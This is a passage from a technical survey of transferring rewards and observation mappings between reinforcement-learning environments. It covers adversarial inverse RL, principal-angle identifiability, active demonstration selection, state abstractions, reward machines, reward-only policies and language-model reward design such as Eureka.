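Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where leaving one particular state earned a reward of 1. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy computed from it was optimal under new transition probabilities. With a reward over states and actions, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the policy computed from it did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

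The next experiment used a small maze in which a wall forced the agent to go around on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target. Only the state-only AIRL reward consistently got new agents to the goal. The state-action rewards led them along the old path, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, the expert was a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, a related method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, and with a policy copied from the expert by GAIL, an adversarial imitation method. The scores are averages over five runs.

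| What carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward, new policy | 130.3 |
| State-only GAN-GCL reward, new policy | −43.4 |
| State-action GAN-GCL reward, new policy | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, no further training | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about the task beyond the expert's movements. But the ant scored well under half of what it did when trained on the true reward, so the AIRL reward either missed much of the task or was hard to learn from. The copied policy also received no further training, and a little fine-tuning made a large difference in Lin and colleagues' experiments with humanoid robots.

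Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance even when the dynamics stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 at imitating the expert when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. The true reward in many robot tasks penalises effort, so it depends on actions, and a state-only reward may be unable to express it.

### When a state-only reward is not enough

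Other researchers had trouble getting AIRL rewards to transfer, and some blamed the decomposability condition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed replacing it with a rank condition. Average the transition probabilities over the expert's choice of action to get a matrix P, whose entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state. With I as the identity matrix, the condition is

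rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

They derive it for a discount factor close to 1. In words, the expert's behaviour must have only one group of states in which it can settle for good. Their example of a failure has three states:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

State 2 can lead to all three states, so the states are linked and decomposability holds. But states 1 and 3 can't be left once entered, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward in this case.

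In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that the condition almost always holds in large environments. They model the unknown transition probabilities as random numbers and prove that the rank is |S| − 1 with high probability as the number of states grows. They extend the proof to environments with a limited number of known obstacles. They infer from this that AIRL's poor transfer comes from the learning algorithm used inside it, not from AIRL itself.

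That inference doesn't hold in general, because neither condition is enough when the dynamics are random. Suppose there are two states, and whatever the agent does, it goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 with probability 0.25. The two states are linked, and P − I has rank 1, which is |S| − 1, so both conditions hold. But the actions make no difference, so the expert picks between them at random. This behaviour is optimal for every state-only reward, including the negative of the true one.

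The rank condition misses this case because P averages over actions and so contains no information about whether the actions matter. The decomposability proof fails because it needs an equation to hold for each possible next state, but when the dynamics are random, behaviour only guarantees that the equation holds on average. The proof works in deterministic environments.

The practical advice in the two papers has better support. Zhang and colleagues ran five transfer tasks with mazes and modified ants, using five random seeds for each. Rewards learned with PPO in the source environment transferred well, especially when they trained the new policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. This combination came close to training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC in the source environment transferred poorly. They explain this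 with a proof that SAC leaves a term in the reward that depends on the source policy. The proof assumes that the expert ignores the entropy bonus while the learner values it, so it may not apply to an expert who is random in the same way as the learner.

### Rewards that depend on the policy they trained against

An adversarial reward can also fail because of how its discriminator is trained, even if the dynamics don't change. The discriminator always trains against the current policy, which is nearly as good as the expert by the end of training. By then, the discriminator may have lost the ability to recognise bad behaviour, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This is a serious problem for reward transfer because the new policy behaves badly at first.

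Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) showed the effect on Half-Cheetah in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They trained a GAIL policy and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a second policy on the true reward and saved its behaviour at every stage, from poor to good. Early discriminators recognised poor behaviour better than the final one, which gave poor behaviour a higher reward than good behaviour even though the environment had not changed.

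They also measured how often a learned reward correctly indicates whether a policy has improved in a new environment. They trained a new policy on the learned reward and checked after each update whether the learned and true rewards agreed that the policy had or had not improved. The new environments had altered gravity, with 20 strengths drawn from between 5.3 and 18.0. The table gives the share of updates on which the two rewards agreed.

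| Robot | State-only AIRL | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Random agreement would give a score of about 0.5, so the state-only AIRL rewards were little better than chance on three robots and misleading on Half-Cheetah.

DARL, the method of Luo and colleagues, makes two changes. It averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators, so that some of them can still evaluate a policy early in its training. It also passes states and actions through encoders penalized for keeping information about the next state, which makes it harder for the reward to encode the dynamics and so allows it to depend on actions. New policies trained on DARL rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Without the penalty on next-state information, the reward still worked in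 the original Half-Cheetah environment, but new agents learned nothing from it under altered gravity. Too strong a penalty removed information the reward needed, so its strength has to be tuned.

### Demonstrations from two environments

Another way to rule out wrong rewards is to watch experts pursue the same goal under different dynamics. In the corridor, the table that rewards pressing right is consistent with an expert who has normal controls, but not with one who has reversed controls and walks to the goal by pressing left.

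Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe when two experts are enough. For dynamics P, the shaping terms form the set

U_P = { v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) : v is any function of the state }

where the sum runs over next states s′. This set is a linear space with |S| dimensions. An expert under P⁰ leaves an ambiguity of U_P⁰, an expert under P¹ leaves U_P¹, and together they leave only what the two spaces share. Both spaces contain the constant rewards, which are harmless because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change the best policy. The experts therefore settle the matter if the spaces share nothing else, which is equivalent to

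rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

The matrix E copies a function of the state across all actions, and the brackets place the two matrices side by side. Rolland and colleagues published this condition in 2022. It assumes that we know each expert's policy exactly, but in practice we have only a limited number of demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built a small example to show how much this matters. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and each episode is equally likely to start in either state. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The experts demonstrate under these dynamics:

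- P⁰: the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does.
- P¹: the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

Suppose the algorithm recovers exactly the wrong reward, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under P⁰, actions have no effect, so the expert acts at random, which is also optimal for the wrong reward. Under P¹, only one action in one state matters, and only slightly. The expert's shortfall under the wrong reward is at most about 25β, so for small β it would take a great many demonstrations to detect the error, even though the rank condition holds for every β above 0.

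An agent is then trained on the recovered reward under new dynamics. In state 0, action 0 keeps the agent there and action 1 takes it to state 1, where it stays forever. (The paper prints the exception as applying in state 1, but recomputing the example gives the published loss only with state 0.) An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 quickly, but the agent with the negated reward stays there on about 96% of its steps. Its expected return is about 4.81 below the best possible value of 16.2, even though half of the episodes start in state 1, where it can't lose any return.

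State 0 follows 75% of the time in one source environment and about 25% of the time in the other. A change in transition probabilities that the agent can't influence reveals nothing about its reward, however large the change is. If β were exactly 0, the two shaping spaces would be identical.

### Measuring useful differences with principal angles

The rank condition gives only a yes or no, so it treats spaces that almost coincide the same way as spaces that are far apart. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger spaces. To find the first angle θ₁, choose a vector of length 1 from each space so that the two point in directions as similar as possible, and measure the angle between them. For each further angle, do the same with vectors perpendicular to those already chosen:

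cos θᵢ = max ⟨v, w⟩, with v in U_P⁰ and w in U_P¹

Both spaces contain the constants, so θ₁ is always 0. The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is above 0. In the two-state example, θ₂ shrinks in proportion to β, which explains why the demonstrations gave so little information about the reward.

Their theorem for two experts says how well a recovered reward transfers. Suppose each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. Then the reward is ε-transferable to every possible dynamics, with

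ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂/2)]

Here η and σ are positive constants that depend on the size of the problem, the discount factor and the temperature. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the upper bound on the loss four times as large, so the demonstrations have to determine the experts' behaviour more precisely to compensate.

With a single expert under P⁰, the other theorem guarantees transfer only to similar dynamics. The loss under new dynamics P is at most

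ε_P = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max(P⁰, P) }

where D is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the other term, which depends only on how far the target is from the source. So someone who wants a widely transferable reward should look for experts in environments with a large θ₂ between them, while someone with one expert should check that θ_max between source and target is small. A standard matrix calculation gives both angles if good estimates of the dynamics are available, for example from a simulator with a manageable number of states.

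The guarantees are too loose to use for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. With standard entropy regularisation, the two-expert bound contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. For R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

The predicted trend appeared in a gridworld experiment. Two experts pursued the same goal, one with a north wind that sometimes pushed the agent an extra cell and the other with an east wind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied the probability of a push from 1% to 100% and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. A higher push probability gave a larger θ₂. They then tested the recovered rewards in two new settings, one with a south wind and one with no wind but shifted action labels. In both settings, rewards learned in stronger winds transferred better.

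### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Changing a robot's load or the friction of the floor often costs a robotics lab less than paying someone to demonstrate a task. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a fixed list.

One method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩, so the learner only has to estimate the weights θ. For each candidate dynamics P, the method computes a matrix H_P(θ), the second derivative of the optimal value with respect to the weights. This matrix measures how strongly the best policy under P responds to changes in each direction of θ. If a change in the weights does not affect the best policy, as with a shaping term, demonstrations under P give no information about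 that change.

Adding up these matrices for all the dynamics chosen so far gives H_k, the information collected after k rounds. The information gain of P is

g_k(P) = ‖ H_k^(−1/2) H_P(θ) H_k^(−1/2) ‖

where the double bars give the matrix's largest eigenvalue. (Where H_k has no inverse, they use a generalised one.) The gain is large when the best policy under P depends on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. Those are also the dynamics under which the current estimate could do worst: Villin and colleagues prove that the loss under P is at most g_k(P) times a factor that grows only logarithmically with k.

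The algorithm has two phases:

1. **Warm-up.** Request demonstrations under each dynamics in turn until the estimate of θ is reliable enough to compute the gains.
2. **Active phase.** Request the next demonstration under the dynamics with the largest estimated gain, update θ, and repeat.

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss over the list is roughly proportional to 1/(nm), ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds if the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and m isn't too large. The rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are on the list, although a longer list can need a longer warm-up. For dynamics outside the list, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that matter there but can't be learned under any of the listed dynamics. More demonstrations can't remove this term, so deciding which dynamics to list matters as much as choosing among them.

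The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues used principal angles to build lists of ten dynamics that were equivalent, similar, uniformly diverse or unevenly diverse. With equivalent dynamics, all the methods did about equally well. The table shows results for the two diverse kinds of list after 100 demonstrations. Each number is the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. "Environment design" is an earlier method by Buening and colleagues that also chooses dynamics adaptively.

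| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy copied under one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred under one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the uniformly diverse list, most of the benefit came from seeing several dynamics, and choosing among them added little. The choice mattered much more on the uneven list. In the bottom two rows, where demonstrations came from only one environment, a copied policy transferred better than an inferred reward, even though retraining with the reward in every target was not counted against it. This is a reason for caution when demonstrations from only one environment are available.

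The other experiment used a list of 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three possible goals. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that taking the mazes in turn reached after 100. This fivefold saving is the largest the researchers report, but their proofs don't cover the variant without a warm-up. The version that used a third of its budget for a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the cells it can reach are all worth the same.

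The proofs also assume that the expert is optimal apart from its deliberate randomness, and that the learner knows the temperature. If the expert is worse than that or the temperature is wrong, the guarantee still holds with an added error proportional to the expert's shortfall. The assumption about features is harder to meet outside small environments. In these experiments every state-action pair had its own feature, so a weighted sum could represent any reward. A robot has too many states for this, and someone would have to choose suitable features before collecting the demonstrations.

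## Choosing observations that still work in the new environment

An interface consists of a reward and an observation mapping φ. Even if the reward stays correct under new dynamics, the new agent needs observations that let it work out how to earn that reward, and interface transfer reuses a φ that was chosen with the source environment in mind.

For an agent without memory, the requirement is as follows. Take any reading o that φ can produce in the target. There must be an action a such that

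Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) for every action a′ and every state s with φ(s) = o

where Q* is the long-run value of an action in the target if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In words, φ may merge states only if the same action is best in all of them. The corridor's wall sensor met this condition in the source but failed it once cell 3 had reversed buttons.

### A variable that mattered only on the new map

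Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, looked for variables that an agent can safely ignore. In their test environment, a taxi drives around a 5-by-5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers the passenger to another. The state consists of the taxi's column, its row, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 500 states. They ran Q-learning 25 times, tested statistically which variables the best action depended on, and turned the results into rules. Two of the rules were:

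- Ignore the destination until the passenger is in the taxi.
- Ignore the taxi's column when it is in a certain row in the lower half of the map, carrying a passenger to the Red landmark in the upper half.

The rule about the destination follows from the task, because the destination doesn't matter until the taxi has picked up the passenger. The rule about the column holds only because every wall on that map is vertical, so driving north is a good move from any column. If a horizontal wall blocks some of the columns, the right move depends on which column the taxi is in. Both rules are correct in the source data, so that data can't be used to tell them apart.

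Jong and Stone moved their rules to 10-by-10 grids with random walls in both directions and trained new policies. Agents with the rules reached an optimal policy much faster than agents without them. But unlike an agent with a frozen φ, these agents could learn to avoid a rule that hid something important. Each rule applied only inside an optional extra action, and the agent still saw the full state when deciding whether to take that action.

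### Enough to act well, but not enough to learn

A state abstraction is a function that merges states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) compares five kinds, which differ in what the merged states must have in common.

| What merged states share | Planning with merged states | Q-learning with merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
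| Every action's value under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Every action's value under optimal play | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the resulting policy is optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

The bottom row is the requirement stated above, so meeting it guarantees that a good policy exists but not that the learner will find it. An example from Jong and Stone shows why. The agent makes two choices, pressing A or B each time. Pressing A first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich room, where either button gives 3. Pressing B first gives 1 and leads to a poor room, where A gives 0 and B gives 1. The policy "A, then B" earns a total of 3, the maximum possible, and the agent can follow it without knowing which room it is in.

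Suppose φ merges the two rooms. Q-learning stores a single set of values for the merged room, so both first presses appear to lead to the same future reward, and B looks better because it gives a reward of 1 immediately. The agent learns to press B twice, for a total reward of 2. An algorithm that compares whole policies by their total return could still find the better policy. A mapping that worked with one algorithm may therefore fail with another, even in the same environment.

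Walsh and colleagues also proposed a procedure for transferring abstractions, which is close to carrying over φ alone:

1. Solve several source environments.
2. Apply one of the five kinds of abstraction to each.
3. List the state variables that each abstraction needs.
4. Keep every variable that at least one source environment needs.
5. Learn a new policy in the target from those variables.

One example is a grid in which the state has a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour, for a penalty that grows with the current colour, or raise the counter, for a fixed penalty, but neither helps it reach the goal. If merged states must have the same value for every action, the procedure keeps X, Y and the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for raising it, even though that action is useless. If merged states must share only the best action and its value,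 the procedure keeps X and Y. If they must share only the best action, it keeps X alone, and planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy in the target environment.

The guarantees in the table carry over to the target only if the number of source environments is large. With few sources or an unusual target, the chosen variables may be insufficient, as Walsh and colleagues acknowledge. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees over a distribution of tasks, but these too apply only to targets drawn from that distribution. Someone reusing an interface from a single source has neither kind of guarantee and should lean towards keeping variables, because an unnecessary variable usually lengthens training, while a missing one can make good behaviour impossible.

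### Features that keep their meaning

Keeping more variables helps only if they are still meaningful in the target environment. A robot's coordinates on a map of one building are precise, but they're no use in another building. *A Framework for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Konidaris, 2006) distinguishes a problem-space, which describes the state in enough detail to make one task Markov, from an agent-space, which is a set of features that exist in every task and keep the same meaning.

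His example is a robot that searches buildings for a heat source. Its position on a map is the problem-space, but the map changes with the building. Its temperature gauge and laser range finder work the same way everywhere, so they form an agent-space. However, the robot can't determine its location from a temperature reading alone, and it may need to move differently in two places with the same reading. Portable features are often incomplete like this, so the agent may also need memory.

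*Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) makes precise what it means for an observation to have the same meaning in different environments. It defines a sensor as a function ξ(θ, s) of a description θ of the environment and its state s. The distance to the nearest wall, for example, depends on both the building's layout and the robot's position. Tasks are related if they share such sensors, and reward-linked if the same sensor also computes the reward in all of them, as when every task gives a fixed reward for finding food. In interface transfer, freezing R is meant to make the source and target tasks reward-linked.

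They call transfer trivial when the tasks are reward-linked and one agent-space is also a problem-space for every task, because a single policy can then serve all the tasks. This doesn't hold when the dynamics change, as when the corridor's controls are reversed. In that case, a shared φ and R give the new agent a well-posed problem, but it still has to train to solve it.

Konidaris and colleagues used agent-space to transfer learned knowledge rather than to define an interface. *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) introduced their method, in which the agent learns each task in its own problem-space and carries over a function L that predicts future reward from agent-space features. L supplies starting estimates for the next task. The experiments still show how much transfer depends on a feature's meaning.

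The agent had to move a rod past obstacles until its tip touched a target. Five beacons gave off signals that faded with distance, and one of them always stood at the target. The agent trained on small workspaces and then faced a 40-by-40 one, which can be solved in 69 steps. Without L, it needed over 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. With L, it needed at most about 70,000 steps after one training task and between 20,000 and 40,000 after six. The number of episodes needed to converge hardly changed.

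The researchers then used a single beacon and kept it at the target during training, but moved it in the test:

b = (1 − η)g + ηr

Here g is the target's position, r is a random position, and η sets how far the beacon is from the target. L helped when η was below 0.5. At η = 1, when the beacon's position was random, the agent could take nearly four times as long as one without L to reach the target for the first time. Training on more tasks made this worse, because the agent had learned to rely more on the beacon.

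Interface transfer avoids part of this penalty because the new policy starts from random weights. It has not learned to follow beacons, and it can learn to ignore one that has become uninformative if φ includes other features that locate the target. The danger is greater if R also uses the beacon, because a reward for approaching it would train the new agent to go to the wrong place.

### A learned encoder as an observation mapping

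So far φ has been a list of named variables or a short program, but it could also be a neural network. An encoder trained in the source and then frozen turns states into inputs for a new policy, so it has to meet the same requirement as a handwritten φ. Unlike with a handwritten φ, nobody can tell which distinctions the encoder keeps by reading it.

In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018) trained such an encoder on simulated robots. It compresses the state s into a vector z of 200 numbers. They trained it together with three other networks: a decoder that reconstructs s from z, a forward model that predicts the next z from the current z and the action, and an inverse model that predicts which action led from one z to the next. The training used 100,000 samples from a robot moving at random and did not use the reward. They then froze the encoder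 and trained a policy and a value function on z.

If only the reward changes, they retrain the policy and value function. If the dynamics change, they keep the encoder and decoder but retrain the forward and inverse models. They describe the value function as staying the same, but it generally changes because the agent's expected return depends on the dynamics, so the value function and policy need retraining too. They also assume that the old encoding still meets the sufficiency requirement, meaning that it contains everything the agent needs under the new dynamics.

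The table compares this method with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, both fine-tuned from the source and trained from scratch. In the new dynamics, the robots had denser bodies and stronger joint damping. The new reward was the negative of the old one, but the table reports scores with the old sign, so lower is better in those rows.

| Change | Robot | Frozen encoder | A3C, fine-tuned | A3C, from scratch |
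|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Swimmer | 66.9 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Dynamics | Ant | 793 | 50 | 35.2 |
| Reward | Swimmer | −86.3 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| Reward | Ant | −908 | −11.8 | 2.2 |

These gains are large, but most of the gain on Ant may have little to do with transfer. In the unchanged Ant environment, the pretrained encoder scored 508 and A3C scored 24.3, a ratio of about 21. Under the new dynamics, the ratio was about 23. The encoder seems to have made learning easier for a weak algorithm whether or not the dynamics changed. Comparing it with an encoder trained from scratch in the target environment would have isolated the value of reusing the old one.

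A further experiment shows that an encoder can keep information without making it usable, so its usefulness depends heavily on what it is trained to predict. With the forward and inverse models removed, the encoder only had to let the decoder reconstruct the state, and the Ant's score fell from 508 to 37.5. With only the inverse model removed, the score was 80.5.

The choice between an encoder and a program depends largely on the available inputs. An encoder can process camera images, which are hard to handle with a hand-written program. But it needs the same input format in the target environment, and it may poorly represent situations missing from its training data. An engineer can check a program, such as those of Jaswal and colleagues, line by line and rewrite one variable when a sensor changes, but every variable in the program needs a data source.

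### Moving a task's steps and rebuilding its event detectors

Some tasks require the agent to remember what it has already done. In an example from *Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu et al., 2023), an agent must collect a sword and a shield in either order. It can't choose where to go next from its position alone, because the choice also depends on which items it already has. φ is therefore insufficient if it includes only the position, however precise.

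An automaton can keep track of this. It has four states, for holding neither item, the sword, the shield or both. A labelling function L connects it to the environment by reporting which events have just occurred. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the environment moves to state s′.
2. L(s′) returns a set of events, such as {sword} or the empty set.
3. The automaton moves from its current state ω to δ(ω, L(s′)), where δ is its transition table.
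4. The agent receives a reward that depends on the automaton's move, such as 1 for completing the set.

An automaton that also specifies rewards in this way is called a reward machine. If the agent observes ω along with the environment's state, the combined problem is Markov, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

Engineers can write the task in linear temporal logic and have software convert it into an automaton. *Skill Transfer for Temporally-Extended Task Specifications* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) explains the main operators: F p means that p happens at some point, G p that p always holds, and p U q that p holds until q happens. The sword-and-shield task is written F sword ∧ F shield. "Don't collect wood until you have the axe, and then collect it" is written F wood ∧ (¬wood U axe).

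The automaton contains no positions, distances or button names, so it can be reused unchanged in a new environment. Singireddy and colleagues used the same automaton for a craftsman task on a grid and in a continuous space with different states and actions. The labelling function is harder to reuse. On a grid, "the agent has reached the factory" can mean that the agent is in a particular cell, but in a continuous space someone has to decide how close to the factory it must be.

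Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, use this portability to argue against defining a task by its rewards, which they consider excellent for controlling an agent but poor for specifying behaviour independently of the environment. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 for every step and 1 for stepping in a puddle. It will walk around the puddle if the detour adds fewer than ten steps, and through it otherwise. The same rewards can therefore lead it through a puddle in a larger building, where the detour may be longer. The formula F goal ∧ G ¬puddle rules out puddles in both buildings. Their language, GLTL, gives each temporal operator a fixed probability of expiring at every step, so that an agent can learn from finite experience whether it is satisfying the formula.

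This moves much of the dependence on the environment into L rather than removing it, and mistakes in L can be just as serious. Suppose a robot must fetch coffee before going to the office, and the detector in the new building never registers coffee. A trip with coffee and a trip without it then produce the same labels but should earn different rewards, so no reward machine that takes those labels as input can reward both correctly. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) gives an example of this kind of failure. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the task ends.

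An algorithm can also learn the labelling function L. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers L and the automaton's transitions together, using pairs of trajectories that must end in different automaton states. But the learned L assigns a label to each individual state, so it doesn't apply to an environment with different states.

It also helps to check what else is transferred with the automaton. In the main method of Singireddy and colleagues, the new agent also receives value estimates from a trained teacher. For each automaton transition, the method averages the teacher's values and mixes the average into the new agent's learning targets with weight 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of times training has sampled the transition. The weight halves after about 693 samples. The method shortened training, but part of the benefit comes from the teacher's experience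 rather than the specification. Another version calculates the values from the automaton without a teacher, but it works well only if the automaton is a good model of the environment.

Liu and colleagues study the opposite case, where the environment and its labels stay fixed and the formula changes. After training on 50 formulas, their agent completed over 90% of 500 new ones by recombining learned skills. This result supports reusing policies, even though the tasks are written as formal specifications.

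### A policy that observes only its rewards

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, take the search for portable observations to an extreme. Their policy receives no images, positions or other sensor readings. Its input is a history of recent rewards and actions:

{(r_{t−k}, a_{t−k}) : k = 0, …, K − 1}

In this set-up, the source and target environments have the same states, actions, dynamics and reward function, but their observations can differ in any way. A policy that ignores those observations can run in both environments with the same weights.

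Such a policy can work because a detailed reward contains information about the state. If an agent on a plane gets a higher reward the closer it is to a goal, it can infer the goal's distance from one reward, but not its direction. After at least two exploratory moves, it can work out the direction from how the reward changed. Byrd and colleagues use a recurrent network to retain this information. They train it by reinforcement learning, with an extra penalty (a − a*)² on the difference between its action a and the action a* of an expert that sees ordinary observations.

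The reward-only policy reached 95% of the score of a policy that sees the state on moving a point to a goal, 66% on balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% on a car-racing game. With a fixed history length, its performance on the point task fell as the number of dimensions rose, from 99% of the maximum reward in one dimension to 96% in three, 86% in five and 57% in six. The state-based policy stayed at 99% throughout.

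The researchers then changed how the environments looked. Swapping the colours made little difference to the scores, as expected for a policy that never receives the image. Without further training, the racing policy also drove in a 3D version of the game, whose dynamics they had matched to the 2D original, and steered a simulated Stretch robot through scans of two real buildings.

The target environment may not supply a reward while the policy is running, so they also tried estimating the reward from images. They collected 100,000 samples from an image version of the pole-balancing task and trained one network to estimate the reward and another to estimate the five-dimensional state. Each policy then took the estimates as input.

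| Policy | Score with true inputs | Score with inputs estimated from images |
|---|---|---|
| State-based | 915 | 189 |
| Reward-based | 836 | 736 |

A random policy scored 193, so the estimated state was useless, while the estimated reward was nearly as good as the true one. The reward, a single number, was evidently easier to learn to estimate from this amount of data than the five numbers in the state, though this comparison covers only one task and one amount of data.

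The reward-only policy can also act as a teacher. In the 3D racing game, a student policy drove using camera images while the teacher labelled the states the student visited with the action to take. The student reportedly came close to optimal performance in 70,000 steps and learned far faster than a policy trained from scratch. This is a little surprising, given that the teacher had reached only 70% of state-based performance in the 2D game. The 70,000 steps also exclude the teacher's training, which is worthwhile if the source takes little compute to simulate or if several targets can share the teacher.

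Byrd and colleagues give a bound on how much an agent loses by seeing only rewards. Suppose it can reconstruct the state from its history with an error of at most ε, and the optimal value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. (This L is a number, not a labelling function.) Then, according to their theorem, the loss is at most

Lε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 100Lε. They expect ε to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if the history length is fixed. This fits the drop to 57%, but the argument is heuristic.

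The theorem needs a stronger assumption. In one counterexample, a light turns red or green at random before every step, and an agent earns 1 for pressing the button of the same colour. Both states have the same optimal value, so L is 0 and the bound on the loss is 0. But an agent that sees only rewards can't predict the next colour, so it guesses right half the time. The argument works if the value of each action, and not just of the best one, changes by at most L per unit of distance. The bound then becomes 2Lε / (1 − γ).

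These experiments test policy reuse, since the trained weights move to the target. They do not test new dynamics. The policy's response to a change in reward depends on what its last action did, so if the steering were reversed, it would probably correct in the wrong direction. The policy also depends on a dense reward. The original racing reward was too sparse, so the researchers replaced it with e^(−d) · cos α, where d is the distance to the next waypoint and α is the angle between the car's heading and the track.

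Computing this reward requires the car's position and heading, which the researchers assume a real robot could get from a localisation system. The reward therefore carries a compressed form of the information that the policy's observations leave out. If d and α are available in the target environment, an engineer could give them to the policy directly. With the dynamics fixed, that policy should transfer too, and it wouldn't need exploratory moves to locate the car. Hiding everything but the reward makes more sense when the agent receives a score without the measurements behind it, or when the score is much easier to estimate than the state, as in the pole-balancing test.

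## Searching for observations and rewards together

Writing φ and R for the five-cell corridor takes a minute, but for robots, engineers mostly work by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards this way. Since 2023, researchers have been using language models to write φ and R, starting with R.

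### Searching for the reward alone

Eureka tackles the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, with Python programs as the candidate rewards and the success metric F as the score. Each round has three steps:

1. Give GPT-4 the task description and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed, and ask for 16 reward programs.
2. Train a policy on each program and measure F.
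3. Show the model the best program, with a record of how F and each term of the reward changed during training, and ask for improved versions.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five searches per task and five rounds per search. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' on 83% of the tasks. In their breakdown, Eureka's rewards were at or above human level on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, so the 83% seems to include ties. Without the term-by-term record, the average score on the 9-task benchmark fell by 28.6%.

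*Text2Reward* (2023) describes a similar system that works from a compact description of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with its rewards performed about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to real robots. They used the language model to generate rewards that encourage safe, smooth motion, then measured how far they could change each physical parameter of the simulator before the trained policy failed. The model used these ranges to select which parameters to vary in a second round of training. A real four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster than one trained with a human-designed set-up.

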